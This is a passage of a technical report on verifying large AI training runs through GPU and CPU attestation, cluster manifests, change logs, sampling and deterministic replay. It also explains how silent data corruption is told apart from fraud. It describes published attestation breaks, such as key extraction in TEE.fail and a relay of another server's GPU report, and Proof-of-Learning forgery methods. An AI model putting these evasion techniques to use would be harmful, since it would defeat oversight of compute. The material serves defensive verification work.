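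Software inside the virtual machine has to link the two reports. It requests the GPU's report through the SPDM session, checks it, and puts its digest in the quote. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GPU derive all their encryption keys from a secret agreed in this session, so a GPU in another server couldn't decrypt the work the driver sends. The quote also contains a measurement of the software, which lets the verifier confirm that the software is a version that carries out these checks. The link is reliable only if the trainer can't substitute modified software or forge the quote.

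*PAL*M* implements this design. Its quote contains the requested operation, the verifier's challenge, and digests of the inputs and outputs. The measurements in the quote include the GPU's attestation. For a training run, the inputs and outputs include the dataset, the settings and the finished model. The team checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving security properties, but their assumptions exclude physical attacks, such as swapping one GPU for another.

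A verifier who uses the vendors' online services also needs to check the link between the processor and the GPU. Intel describes an arrangement in which its own service verifies the processor and NVIDIA's independently verifies the GPU. Two successful results don't establish that the processor and the GPU were working together.

The reports also have to belong to the same session. When a GPU resets, it deletes the session's keys, and the driver may load different firmware before opening a new session, so a report from before the reset is not evidence of which firmware runs afterward. Each reset therefore requires a new attestation, which is substantial work when a run uses thousands of machines for months.

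### A driver update

Suppose a run has reached step 40,000 with driver 580.10 when the server restarts. In the next GPU report, record 17 has changed from a41f... to c7d2..., while the other 63 records are unchanged. (The version number and digests are invented.) The verifier has to decide whether someone installed an update or tampered with the machine.

It starts with the driver version in the new report. The names of NVIDIA's reference files contain the exact version, as the examples in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* show, so the verifier should fetch the file for the version now in use and check NVIDIA's signature on it. It then checks the digest of the kernel driver in the CPU's measurements. These are three of the possible outcomes:

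| Version reported | Record 17 | Kernel driver's digest | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580.20 | Matches the reference for 580.20 | Matches the 580.20 package | Genuine update |
| 580.10 | Doesn't match the reference for 580.10 | Matches the 580.10 package | Hardware change or tampering |
| 580.10 | Unchanged | Matches no released package | Modified driver |

A genuine update still needs the verifier's approval. NVIDIA's reference values show that NVIDIA released the firmware, but an old release with a known security flaw may still have valid reference values. The verifier should keep its own list of permitted versions. If driver 580.20 is on the list, the trainer writes a new manifest and puts the new root in the next checkpoint record, along with the old root and the step at which the change took effect. Anyone who replays a step from before the change then knows to use the old driver.

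The second outcome can have an innocent explanation. NVIDIA issued an advisory about GPUs of the H100's generation that failed attestation after a memory repair. The repair permanently disables a faulty memory channel, which alters the hardware measurements, and drivers before version 550.127.05 didn't recognise the altered values as valid. The verifier may not be able to tell from the mismatch which component changed, because the reference files give many records only generic numbered names. The verifier should keep the machine out of the run, ask the trainer to install a driver that recognises the repair, and attest again with a new nonce. If the machine still fails, the verifier should replay some of the steps the machine has computed since its last good report.

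In the third outcome, the GPU's report is the same as before. Only the CPU's measurements show the change, so a verifier who relied on the GPU's attestation alone would accept the machine.

### What confidential computing costs

The best recent figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), by Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai. They trained models on eight NVIDIA B200s in one server, with protection on and then off.

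| Model and number format | Time without protection | Time with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A 13% slowdown would extend a 100-day training run to 113 days. The paper's summary gives the training slowdown as 10 to 13%, which leaves out the 8-bit result. Matrix multiplications ran at normal speed, and Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

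An earlier study found far higher costs. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, report that protection made training on four H100s 8.68 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for the language model GPT-2-XL. In their setup, each GPU holds a full copy of the model, and the GPUs add up their gradients in a ring. With *n* GPUs and *k* all-reduce operations per training step, they count

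4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

rounds of encryption or decryption, each with an integrity check. GPT-2-XL needs 142 all-reduces per step, so four GPUs give 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 rounds. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches cut the slowdown to about three times.

These figures are a poor guide to current hardware. NVIDIA hadn't released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so the team wrote its own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs' ordinary computing units. They compared this code with real confidential mode on one GPU, where there is no traffic between GPUs. GPT-2-XL also processed only one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to overlap with the delays. The 2026 measurements are a better guide because they used NVIDIA's encryption, but they come from a single server. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode also blocks direct transfers between a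 GPU and a network card, so data moving between servers has to pass through both CPUs. They didn't measure how this affects performance.

Confidential mode can also change the software environment it is supposed to protect. Asad and Grunseid found that it blocks multicast, a feature of the switches between GPUs, so kernels that depend on multicast fall back to other code. It also makes the timing function used by automatic tuners unreliable and turns off the tracing of GPU kernels. The first two effects could change which kernels run, and therefore the bits of the result, though the study measured only speed. The loss of tracing removes a convenient way to log which kernels ran. The manifest should record whether confidential mode was on, and a verifier who replays steps with it off should first test whether the mode affects the result.

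In the *PAL*M* prototype, producing the processor's and the GPU's attestation evidence took about a second. Measuring the data can take longer. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* reports that the overhead of measurement and attestation in *PAL*M* was 0.01% for training with the dataset in memory, 5.66% for training that read it from disk, and 0.09 to 1.35% for fine-tuning. This overhead is in addition to the slowdown from confidential mode. The training test used a model of only 124 million parameters, so the percentages may be different for a large model.

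#### Hashing a large model

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU. These figures are rough. The paper also estimates that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, or only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. At that faster rate, hashing a two-terabyte checkpoint in one pass would take 12 to 24 minutes. A Merkle tree shortens this by letting many processor cores hash different pieces at once.

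The trainer has to copy weights from the GPU before hashing them on the CPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for protected copies, so copying 100 gigabytes from one GPU takes about 10 seconds. Several GPUs can copy their shares in parallel. Hashing on the GPU avoids the copy, but then the verifier has to trust the GPU kernel that computes the hash, and the GPU's report doesn't measure that kernel. The loading program on the CPU would have to record the kernel's digest before the kernel ran.

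### Published breaks

Attestation depends on the signing keys never leaving the chips. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that they could extract attestation keys from Intel servers that still had Intel's highest trust status. The attack required physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000. With one of these keys, they could sign false TDX reports on any processor.

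The team also defeated GPU attestation, without needing a key from an NVIDIA chip. They presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, then ran GPU programs without any protection while passing attestation. This two-server trick, described above, works because a forged quote can contain a false link between the processor and the GPU. AMD's equivalent of TDX is affected too. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they extracted cryptographic keys from it even with AMD's newer protection against such leaks turned on.

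Intel and AMD published advisories, according to SecurityWeek, but SC Media reported that neither planned to issue mitigations. Both companies consider physical attacks of this type outside the scope of their products' defenses. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, Intel assigned no vulnerability number and can't fix the memory encryption with a processor update, while AMD plans no new firmware. The attack affects every TDX-capable processor since the fourth generation of Intel's Xeon Scalable line, according to the same post.

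The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a cloud company and trusts the company to guard the building. It is little help to a verifier checking a developer that owns its data centre, because the developer is under suspicion and has physical access to every machine. NVIDIA's protection has a similar limit. Gu and colleagues note that its threat model excludes an attacker who opens the GPU's package, and that the GPU doesn't encrypt its memory.

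Some attacks have needed no physical access. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023), which it describes as the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's confidential virtual machines, and two 2024 attacks on TDX, TDXdown and Heckler. In February 2025, Google found a flaw in how AMD processors checked the signatures on their internal code, which would have let an attacker load malicious code on a supposedly protected machine. Gu and colleagues found lesser problems on the H100, where the host could see some information about the commands between the driver and the GPU. This leak, which they reported to NVIDIA, doesn't let anyone forge an attestation report.

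### What one leaked key does to the others

Each Intel processor has its own key, so extracting one doesn't reveal the rest. But a verifier that accepts a quote from any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor will also accept one signed with the extracted key. Whoever holds that key can imitate any number of machines running any software. Genuine quotes also become less convincing, because the verifier can't tell them from forgeries.

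If a verifier accepts *N* processors and each processor's key has an independent chance *q* of leaking, the chance that at least one key has leaked is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is one in 100,000. A verifier that accepts any of a million processors is then almost certain to accept a leaked key. If it accepts only the 1,000 processors in the trainer's cluster, the chance falls to about 1%. The verifier should therefore register every processor and GPU in the cluster before the run and reject all others. It can recognize GPUs by the unique identifier in NVIDIA's claims. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of specific processors known to be in secure locations, and say that several projects are introducing such lists or checks on a machine's location.

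A list works well against outsiders, but a developer who owns the listed machines can choose which one to attack, so the calculation, which assumes that keys leak by chance, doesn't apply. The verifier would also need to control physical access to the machines, for example through inspectors or tamper-evident seals fitted before the machines enter service.

Intel or NVIDIA can revoke a key once someone discovers that it leaked, but a forged report looks the same as a real one, so the leak may be discovered late or never. An outside timestamp on an older report shows that it existed before the revocation, but not before the leak. Unless the verifier can establish when the key leaked, it should treat all of that machine's reports as unsupported claims by the trainer. Checkpoints from the same period are still useful, because a leaked attestation key doesn't help a trainer make false checkpoints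 pass a replay.

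## Covering a large and mixed cluster for a whole run

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 servers if each holds eight. Running the single-server protocol on all of them would give the verifier thousands of valid reports, each about one machine at one moment. The verifier still wouldn't know which machines did the training, what connected them, or what changed after each report.

At this scale, changes happen several times a day. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports one failure every three hours for a cluster of 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, 10,000 GPUs would have a failure about every five hours, or nearly 500 in a 100-day run. The paper attributes 30% of failures to GPUs and the NVLink connections between them, and 17% to GPU memory, so a couple of hundred of these failures might end with someone replacing a GPU or a whole server.

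Operators also patch drivers during a run, and they rarely update 1,250 servers at once, so old and new versions work side by side. A developer short of chips may combine several GPU generations or vendors. If a B200 replaces a failed H100, it may round its share of the gradient differently from then on, and a replay has to use the B200's arithmetic for those steps.

### Switches, network cards and cabling

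Switches and the network layout can change the order in which gradients are added, which can change the weights. An attacker who controls a switch could also alter unencrypted gradients on their way between GPUs.

NVIDIA documents attestation for the switch trays that connect the GPUs in its GB200 racks. Each tray has five components that sign their own measurements through SPDM: the management controller, the boot firmware of the tray's processor, a programmable logic chip and two NVLink switch chips. A Trusted Platform Module signs a sixth report, which covers the boot loaders and some of the boot settings. NVIDIA issues certificates for the signing keys, as it does for its GPUs.

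A verifier can fetch the five SPDM reports from the tray's management controller, but has to get the sixth through a separate management network. In one of the two interfaces for the SPDM reports, the nonce is optional and the management controller generates one if the caller leaves it out, so a verifier should always supply its own.

The two switch chips share one set of reference values. NVIDIA expects them to run the same firmware except briefly during an update. If their firmware differs for longer, the verifier should ask for an explanation.

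Network cards can also attest. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 cards, the BlueField-3 (a network card with its own processor) and the sixth-generation NVLink switch chip. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* adds that the company publishes reference values for all of these cards, but its list of devices doesn't include the switch chip.

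These reports cover firmware and boot settings, not cabling, so the trainer has to declare the cable layout and the verifier has to inspect or test it. Measuring transfer speeds between pairs of GPUs would expose a large error in the declared layout, but probably not two swapped cables of the same type.

Valid reports from every component also don't show that the components belong to the same rack. In a conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA described the company's approach to attesting a rack of its latest design, Vera Rubin, as a single system. They listed problems the industry still has to solve, including how to bind separate components together to prevent relay and substitution attacks. A verifier therefore shouldn't assume that a rack's vendor has ruled out the two-server trick described earlier.

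### What each vendor's hardware can attest

As of late 2026, **NVIDIA** has published the most documentation on this. Its monitoring service for large numbers of GPUs, Fleet Intelligence, runs an agent on each server that collects a signed report from every GPU, daily or on demand. NVIDIA checks the reports against its own reference values and shows the GPUs' owner a pass or fail on a dashboard. The service monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but attests only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For an H100, the verifier has to use the confidential-computing route described earlier.

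NVIDIA designed Fleet Intelligence for owners who want to find faulty or misconfigured machines. Its announcement doesn't describe a way for an outside verifier to send its own nonce. A trainer could download a report from the dashboard and give it to the verifier, but the verifier would do better to collect the GPUs' signed evidence directly.

**AMD** claims attestation for its MI350 series but publishes little about it. The MI355X data sheet lists secure boot and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation", which AMD says verifies that a GPU is authentic. In the DICE standard, a device derives keys from a built-in secret and a measurement of its firmware, so changing the firmware changes the keys. No public AMD document appears to give the format of the GPU's report or the reference values to compare it with. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* does describe the measurements and reference file for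 another product, the MA35D video-processing card.

AMD (2026) mentions secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs in its announcement of the newer MI400 series, but it doesn't mention attestation there or on the product page. The MI400's rack, Helios, is a reference design that other manufacturers build, so a verifier would probably need reference values for some components from each manufacturer. AMD's SEV-TIO technology for processors lets a confidential virtual machine retrieve a device's identity and configuration before trusting it. This could connect a GPU's report to the processor's, but only for GPUs that support it.

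**Google** can attest its AI chips, called TPUs, but mainly to itself. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that answers requests from users' devices on TPUs from the sixth generation onward. A security chip called Titan anchors measurements of each machine's software, from the first code that can change up to the operating system. Google's systems compare these measurements with internal reference values and give credentials only to machines that pass. Google publishes digests of the service's application programs and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

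The security company NCC Group reviewed the service for Google. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found strong protection against a rogue employee. But Google as a whole could still defeat the system by having its central authorisation server approve modified software. That risk is acceptable for a user who trusts Google with private messages. If Google trains a model on its own TPUs, however, it is the trainer, the chip designer and the party checking the evidence. The service also runs only finished models, and Google appears to have published nothing on attesting a TPU training run to outsiders. Google Cloud names NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs as the accelerator in its confidential computing offers.

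**AWS**, Amazon's cloud division, attests the virtual server that hosts its Trainium chips. It opened the feature to servers with AI chips in September 2025 (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, customers build a system image, compute its reference values themselves, and can prove to any party that a server is running that image. AWS's key-management service can automatically check a server against those values and release a decryption key only if it passes.

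This is better for binding a toolchain than a vendor's list of approved releases, because the reference values can come directly from the trainer's manifest. But the report covers only software that the customer installs. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the hypervisor signs the report, and the two registers for AWS's own boot code hold constant values so that AWS can update that code. None of the listed registers covers the accelerator's firmware. The verifier therefore has to trust AWS for everything below the operating system, which is reasonable if the trainer is an AWS customer but not if the trainer is AWS. The European edition of AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists the servers with Trainium2 chips but not the newer Trn3 servers.

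| Hardware | What it attests | Who checks | Whose reference values | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Firmware and settings of GPUs; firmware of switches and network cards | NVIDIA's service or the verifier's own software | NVIDIA's | Proof of cabling |
| AMD MI350 series | That the GPU is authentic, according to AMD | Not stated | Not stated | Report format and reference values |
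| AMD MI400 series | Nothing stated | Not stated | Not stated | Whether it supports attestation |
| Google TPU, sixth generation onward | Software up to the operating system | Google's internal systems | Google's, for internal use | Any attestation of training to outsiders |
| AWS Trainium2 | The customer's system image and boot settings | AWS or any party the customer chooses | The customer's | Measurements of the chip's firmware |

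In a cluster that mixes these vendors, some machines will be backed by strong evidence and others only by the trainer's word. The manifest should list the kind of evidence for each entry, and the verifier should replay more of the work done on machines that can't attest.

### NVIDIA's runtime inventory

In November 2026, NVIDIA added a tool that records which AI programs are running on a cluster. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) explains that the tool combines two open-source projects. NVIDIA's AI Cluster Runtime produces "recipes", which fix the versions of drivers and other components for a given type of hardware. Google's k8s-aibom watches Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, and writes a CycloneDX record of each AI program it recognises, with a confidence level and pointers to the evidence.

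The tool reports a configuration but does not attest it. It gets its information from Kubernetes, which the cluster's operator controls, so an operator who feeds false entries to Kubernetes will get a false record. The description does not connect the record to a signed measurement from a GPU or a processor. The cluster software's `--attest` option signs the files for a deployment before anyone installs them, so the signature shows who approved the configuration but does not show what a server ran later.

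The coverage is also partial. The operator has to opt in each part of the cluster, and the tool records a workload only if its type is supported and it carries a recognised sign of AI. The two recipes that include the tool by default are for inference, though users can add it to other recipes for Google's Kubernetes service. The tool wouldn't record a training job that runs outside Kubernetes.

The inventory is still useful to an honest trainer. Container images often have labels such as `:latest`, and two servers that download the same label a week apart can get different code. The tool can help find such differences, and it needs only about four requests to Kubernetes a minute, a few thousandths of a processor core and roughly 30 megabytes of memory. A trainer could use its records to fill in the manifest, as long as a measured disk or another independent check confirms them.

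### Configuration classes and a tree of GPUs

A verifier doesn't need to study 1,250 manifests. Most servers in a cluster are identical except for their serial numbers, so the trainer can group them into configuration classes, each with one manifest. Here is an invented example:

| Class | GPU | Driver | Number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | H100 | 580.10 | 5,600 |
| B | H100 | 580.20 | 400 |
| C | B200 | 580.20 | 3,992 |
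| D | B200, newer firmware | 580.20 | 8 |

Class B consists of servers that have already received an update, and class D is a single replacement server. The verifier reviews four manifests and then checks that each machine belongs to its stated class. The H100s with repaired memory don't need their own class if the manifest for their class lists both sets of valid measurements.

The trainer then builds a Merkle tree with one leaf per GPU. Each leaf contains the digest of the manifest for the GPU's class, the identifiers of the GPU and its server, the GPU's attestation certificate and its place in the network. Switches and network cards can go in a second tree. For 10,000 GPUs, a binary tree needs 14 levels of branching, which give it room for 16,384 leaves, because 13 levels have room for only 8,192. To prove that a GPU is in the tree, the trainer supplies its leaf and 14 neighbouring digests.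 At 32 bytes each, the digests take up 448 bytes.

The tree's main benefit is that the trainer can show the entry for one GPU while keeping the rest of the cluster private, using a separate salt in each leaf. Saving space matters less, because all 10,000 leaf digests would fit in 320 kilobytes.

The sampling formula for segments of a run also applies to GPUs. Checking 300 GPUs at random gives a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of the cluster, but only a 3% chance of finding a single bad GPU among 10,000.

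The verifier is more likely to catch a wrong driver if the 300 GPUs it checks are all in different servers, because a wrong driver affects all eight GPUs in a server. Suppose 12 of the 1,250 servers have one, which is again about 1% of the cluster. Checking one GPU in each of 300 servers finds the problem with 96% probability. Checking all 304 GPUs in 38 servers finds it only about 31% of the time.

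The verifier should check a few GPUs from every class, and all of them in a class as small as D. A random sample of 300 GPUs from the whole cluster would include one from class D only 22% of the time, and an unusual machine is more likely to have something wrong with it.

Attestation itself hardly requires sampling. The servers can produce their evidence quickly and in parallel, so a verifier can collect reports from all 10,000 GPUs. Sampling makes sense for checks that take much more effort, such as replaying a GPU's work or opening a server to inspect it.

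### Logging changes and assigning steps to machines

The tree describes the cluster at one moment, so the trainer also needs a log that records every change during the run. Each entry contains the training step, the time, the reason for the change, the old and new roots of the tree, and a digest of any new attestation evidence. It also contains the digest of the previous entry, and the trainer signs it. Part of such a log might look like this:

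| Step | Change | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Run starts with 10,000 GPUs in classes A to D | First root |
| 41,200 | Server 417 fails and a spare H100 server replaces it | Eight leaves change |
| 60,000 | 50 servers move from driver 580.10 to 580.20 | 400 leaves move from class A to B |
| 60,000 | One switch tray receives new firmware | The switch tree changes |

The trainer should send each new entry to the verifier or a public log immediately. Otherwise, since it holds the signing key, it could rewrite the whole log before anyone sees it. Public logs such as those for website certificates can also produce a short proof that an old version of the log is the beginning of the new one, so the verifier doesn't have to download everything again. Spare machines must be on the verifier's list of permitted processors and GPUs before the run starts. If they aren't, the trainer could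 replace a failed machine with an unknown one.

The log also has to show which GPU did which part of each step. Distributed training software gives every GPU a number, called its rank, which usually determines its share of the data and the model. After every change, the trainer records which leaf of the tree holds each rank. Two bytes can identify one of 10,000 leaves, so a full list takes 20 kilobytes and 500 lists take 10 megabytes. Each checkpoint record includes the digest of the latest log entry.

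This assignment is still the trainer's claim. To make it testable, each GPU can record a digest of the gradient it contributes at every step. For 10,000 GPUs and 200,000 steps, the digests take up 64 gigabytes, far less than a checkpoint of several terabytes. If hashing every gradient in full slows training too much, the trainer could hash a compressed version, like the sketches in Training Witnesses. The digests let the verifier replay one GPU's share of a step instead of the whole cluster's.

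The log can also help find work that the trainer didn't declare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours are left for a forbidden training run. For example, 10,000 GPUs provide 24 million GPU-hours in 100 days. If the log accounts for 21 million GPU-hours of training and 2 million of failures and restarts, 1 million remain unexplained, equivalent to about 417 GPUs running for the full 100 days.

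This calculation doesn't cover GPUs that the trainer never declared. For those, Scher and Thiergart suggest physical inspections and limits on how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. They propose these limits mainly to prevent large training runs, by allowing enough traffic for a model's answers but too little for gradients. The same limit around a declared cluster would make it hard for outside GPUs to contribute. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they review need years of research and development, though inspectors could start counting chips immediately.

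#### How often to challenge the machines

The verifier should require a new attestation after every reset and also send challenges at random times, because a trainer who knows that the check comes at midnight can change the software at 1 a.m. and restore it before the next check.

If each GPU receives challenges at random, once every *T* days on average, the chance of catching a change that lasts *t* days is

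1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

If the verifier challenges each GPU once a day, it has a 95% chance of detecting a change to one GPU that lasts three days, but only a 4% chance if the change lasts an hour. If the trainer changes 100 GPUs for an hour each, the verifier has a 98% chance of catching at least one. The whole cluster would produce about seven reports a minute, which is easily manageable.

Some GPUs will fail to answer because they have broken down. The verifier should set a deadline for answers and check that each missed answer has an explanation in the log. If the same machine repeatedly fails to answer without explanation, the verifier has reason to inspect it and replay its recent work.

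### When an honest chip computes wrongly

A replay can fail even if the manifest is accurate and the trainer is honest, because chips sometimes return a wrong result without any sign of an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Unlike the rounding differences discussed earlier, it produces a result that is wrong even for that chip. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), the Chinese company ByteDance notes that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update for every machine in the run.

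Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices. The faults can depend on the data, voltage, temperature and age of the chip, and some appear only after months of use. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) measured how often AI accelerators known to be defective make errors during training. The defective chips made errors repeatedly, at a median rate of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days per chip.

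These figures suggest that a cluster of 10,000 GPUs has about ten defective ones, which together produce a wrong output every four or five days, or 22 in a 100-day run. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different hardware and the second is a median, but it is close to what developers have seen. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini, and six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. Meta's count leaves out any corruption that didn't stop the run.

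Suppose the 100-day run has 200,000 steps and the trainer saves a checkpoint every 200 steps, which gives 1,000 segments. If the 22 errors fall in different segments, 2.2% of the segments will fail a bit-for-bit replay. A verifier who replays 30 segments has about a 50% chance of finding at least one failure in an honest run, so one failed segment is weak evidence of fraud. Four or more failures would occur by chance less than 1% of the time at this error rate, but about 14% of the time if the true rate were three times as high. The verifier therefore needs an estimate of the actual cluster's error rate before setting a limit on failed segments.

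#### Telling corruption from fraud

The verifier can learn more from a failed segment by taking these steps:

1. Use the recorded digests to find the first step, and the GPU within it, where the replay and the record differ.
2. Recompute that GPU's share on two other GPUs of the same class.
3. If these two disagree with each other, check whether some operation is non-deterministic or one of the two is defective.
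4. If both match the trainer's record, suspect the verifier's own hardware, which can be defective too.
5. If both match the replay, look up the suspect GPU's history in the log, including earlier errors, alarms and repairs.

Random corruption should usually start with one GPU in one step. Errors that begin on many GPUs at once point to a wrong manifest, different data or deliberate changes. A log entry made when the error occurred helps the trainer more than an explanation given after the verifier has found the error.

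A suspect GPU that passes a retest may still have caused the error. At the median error rate, a defective chip has only about a 2% chance of making another error in a day, although repeating the same computation at the same temperature may raise that chance. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from a large production cluster and found that the usual small test programs miss over 60% of defective devices.

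The pattern of the wrong numbers may provide some evidence of whether a hardware fault caused them. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU. It describes which bits tend to flip together and how the errors line up with the groups of threads that a GPU runs in parallel. The verifier can compare the wrong numbers with these patterns only if the trainer kept the numbers themselves, because a digest does not preserve the pattern. A dishonest trainer could also imitate the pattern of a real fault.

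Detecting errors during training would leave fewer for the verifier to explain. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds checks that request a replay before a suspicious result can affect the weights. In tests on two models with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, the checks detected 63% and 71% of inserted errors, but only 41% and 43% of the smallest ones, which altered ten numbers. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps without inserted errors. Such checks help keep training stable, but they would miss many small errors that still break an exact match.

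A corrupted step also affects the rest of its segment, because the wrong gradient changes the trainer's weights and the verifier's replay no longer matches them. Unless the trainer saved the wrong gradient or the weights after it, the verifier can't check the steps from there to the next checkpoint. A dishonest trainer could blame an early error on corruption and hide other changes in the steps that follow.

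The simplest remedy is to go back to the last good checkpoint and recompute, which removes the wrong result whatever caused it. *Silent data corruption* says that Google used deterministic training so that it could replay steps and recalculate the weight updates after detecting corruption. In the example, repeating one segment takes 2.4 hours. But the trainer has to discard everything computed since that checkpoint, so an error that the verifier finds a week later means losing a week of training. The verifier should therefore replay its samples soon after the trainer commits to them, and the two sides should agree before the run starts on when a mismatch requires going back to a checkpoint.

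## Replaying steps on different hardware with rounding records or simulated arithmetic

The simplest replay uses the same model of GPU and the same toolchain as the original run. The verifier loads the checkpoint that precedes the chosen segment, restores the states of the optimizer and random number generators, starts the container listed in the manifest, and runs the recorded steps on the recorded data. It then compares the digest of the resulting weights with the one the trainer committed to. If every kernel is deterministic, this needs no tolerance or extra records. Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights from repeated runs on one GPU architecture in both of their training tasks. Training Witnesses repeats steps on the trainer's own machine, but here the verifier uses machines it controls, so a driver that secretly changed the trainer's arithmetic would cause a mismatch.

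The drawback is that the verifier must own the right hardware and keep it working. To check a run five years later, it needs GPUs of the original model, compatible servers, and the original driver and libraries, which may have known security flaws by then. It also needs a lot of computing time. In the earlier example of a 100-day run on 10,000 GPUs, one segment of 200 steps takes 24,000 GPU-hours. A verifier with 100 GPUs could compute the 10,000 shares of each step in batches and add the gradients in the recorded order, but one segment would take ten days.

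The verifier may be able to replay steps on a different chip from the trainer's. Cankaya ran a 7-billion-parameter language model on two versions of the H100 and on the newer H200, and got the same bits from all three. This result goes beyond NVIDIA's guarantee for cuBLAS, which requires the same number of multiprocessors, so the verifier should test the trainer's own kernels on both the trainer's chip and its own while it still has both.

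### Why a close match isn't enough

A verifier with a different GPU could accept weights that are close but not identical to the trainer's. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed such a scheme. The trainer saves its weights regularly, and the verifier recomputes some of the steps between saves. It accepts a step if its own weights are within a set distance of the saved ones.

That distance also helps forgers. Someone who steals a finished model and wants to claim they trained it can invent a series of checkpoints that leads from random weights to the stolen ones in moves smaller than the permitted distance, then alter the training examples until each step barely changes the weights. When the verifier recomputes a step, the weights hardly move, so they end up within the permitted distance of the next invented checkpoint. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) notes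 that its attacks depend on the forger being free to alter the data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes attacks that always produce a forgery the check accepts. A forged record can also name data other than what the trainer used. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), this in effect deletes examples from the model's training set.

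Committing to the data before training would make these forgeries harder, but a tolerance would still hide other changes. Cankaya measured how well a verifier can detect different settings when it replays A100 inference on an H100, or the reverse. Using another attention kernel caused differences 5 to 10 times as large as those between the chips, so the verifier could detect it. Changing the batch size or splitting the model over more GPUs caused differences no larger than those between the chips.

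### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues developed a method that lets a trainer and a verifier with different types of GPU produce exactly the same trained model. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits of a result, so the trainer computes with more digits than the model needs and then rounds off the extra ones. In their experiments, the trainer computes in 64-bit floating point (FP64) and rounds the output of every layer to FP32 in both the forward and the backward pass.

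Rounding removes almost every difference, but not when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the verifier follows the record. Here is how this works with rounding to two decimal places:

| Trainer's result | Verifier's result | After ordinary rounding | Trainer's record | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23499 | 1.23501 | 1.23 and 1.24 | "Down" | Rounds down to 1.23 |
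| 1.23001 | 1.22999 | 1.23 and 1.23 | "Ignore" | Keeps 1.23 |

The second row shows why the trainer can't record a rounding direction for every result. The trainer rounded 1.23001 down to 1.23, but if the verifier also rounded its 1.22999 down, it would get 1.22. The trainer therefore records "ignore" whenever its result is within a threshold of the rounded value.

The team tested every pairing of the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti, three NVIDIA GPUs from different generations. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on Shakespeare. With the rounding records, the trainer and verifier got identical weights in every case.

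| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Log per step, one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log per step, packed and compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Entries the verifier needs per step | About 25 | About 21 |
| Trainer's time, compared with no rounding or logging | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Verifier's time, on the same basis | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |

The team had to handle random numbers separately. Given the same seed, PyTorch produced the same random numbers on all the GPUs the team compared only if it generated no more than 40,960 at once. As the count rose above that, more and more of the GPUs produced different numbers. The team solved this by generating the numbers for dropout in smaller pieces and joining them.

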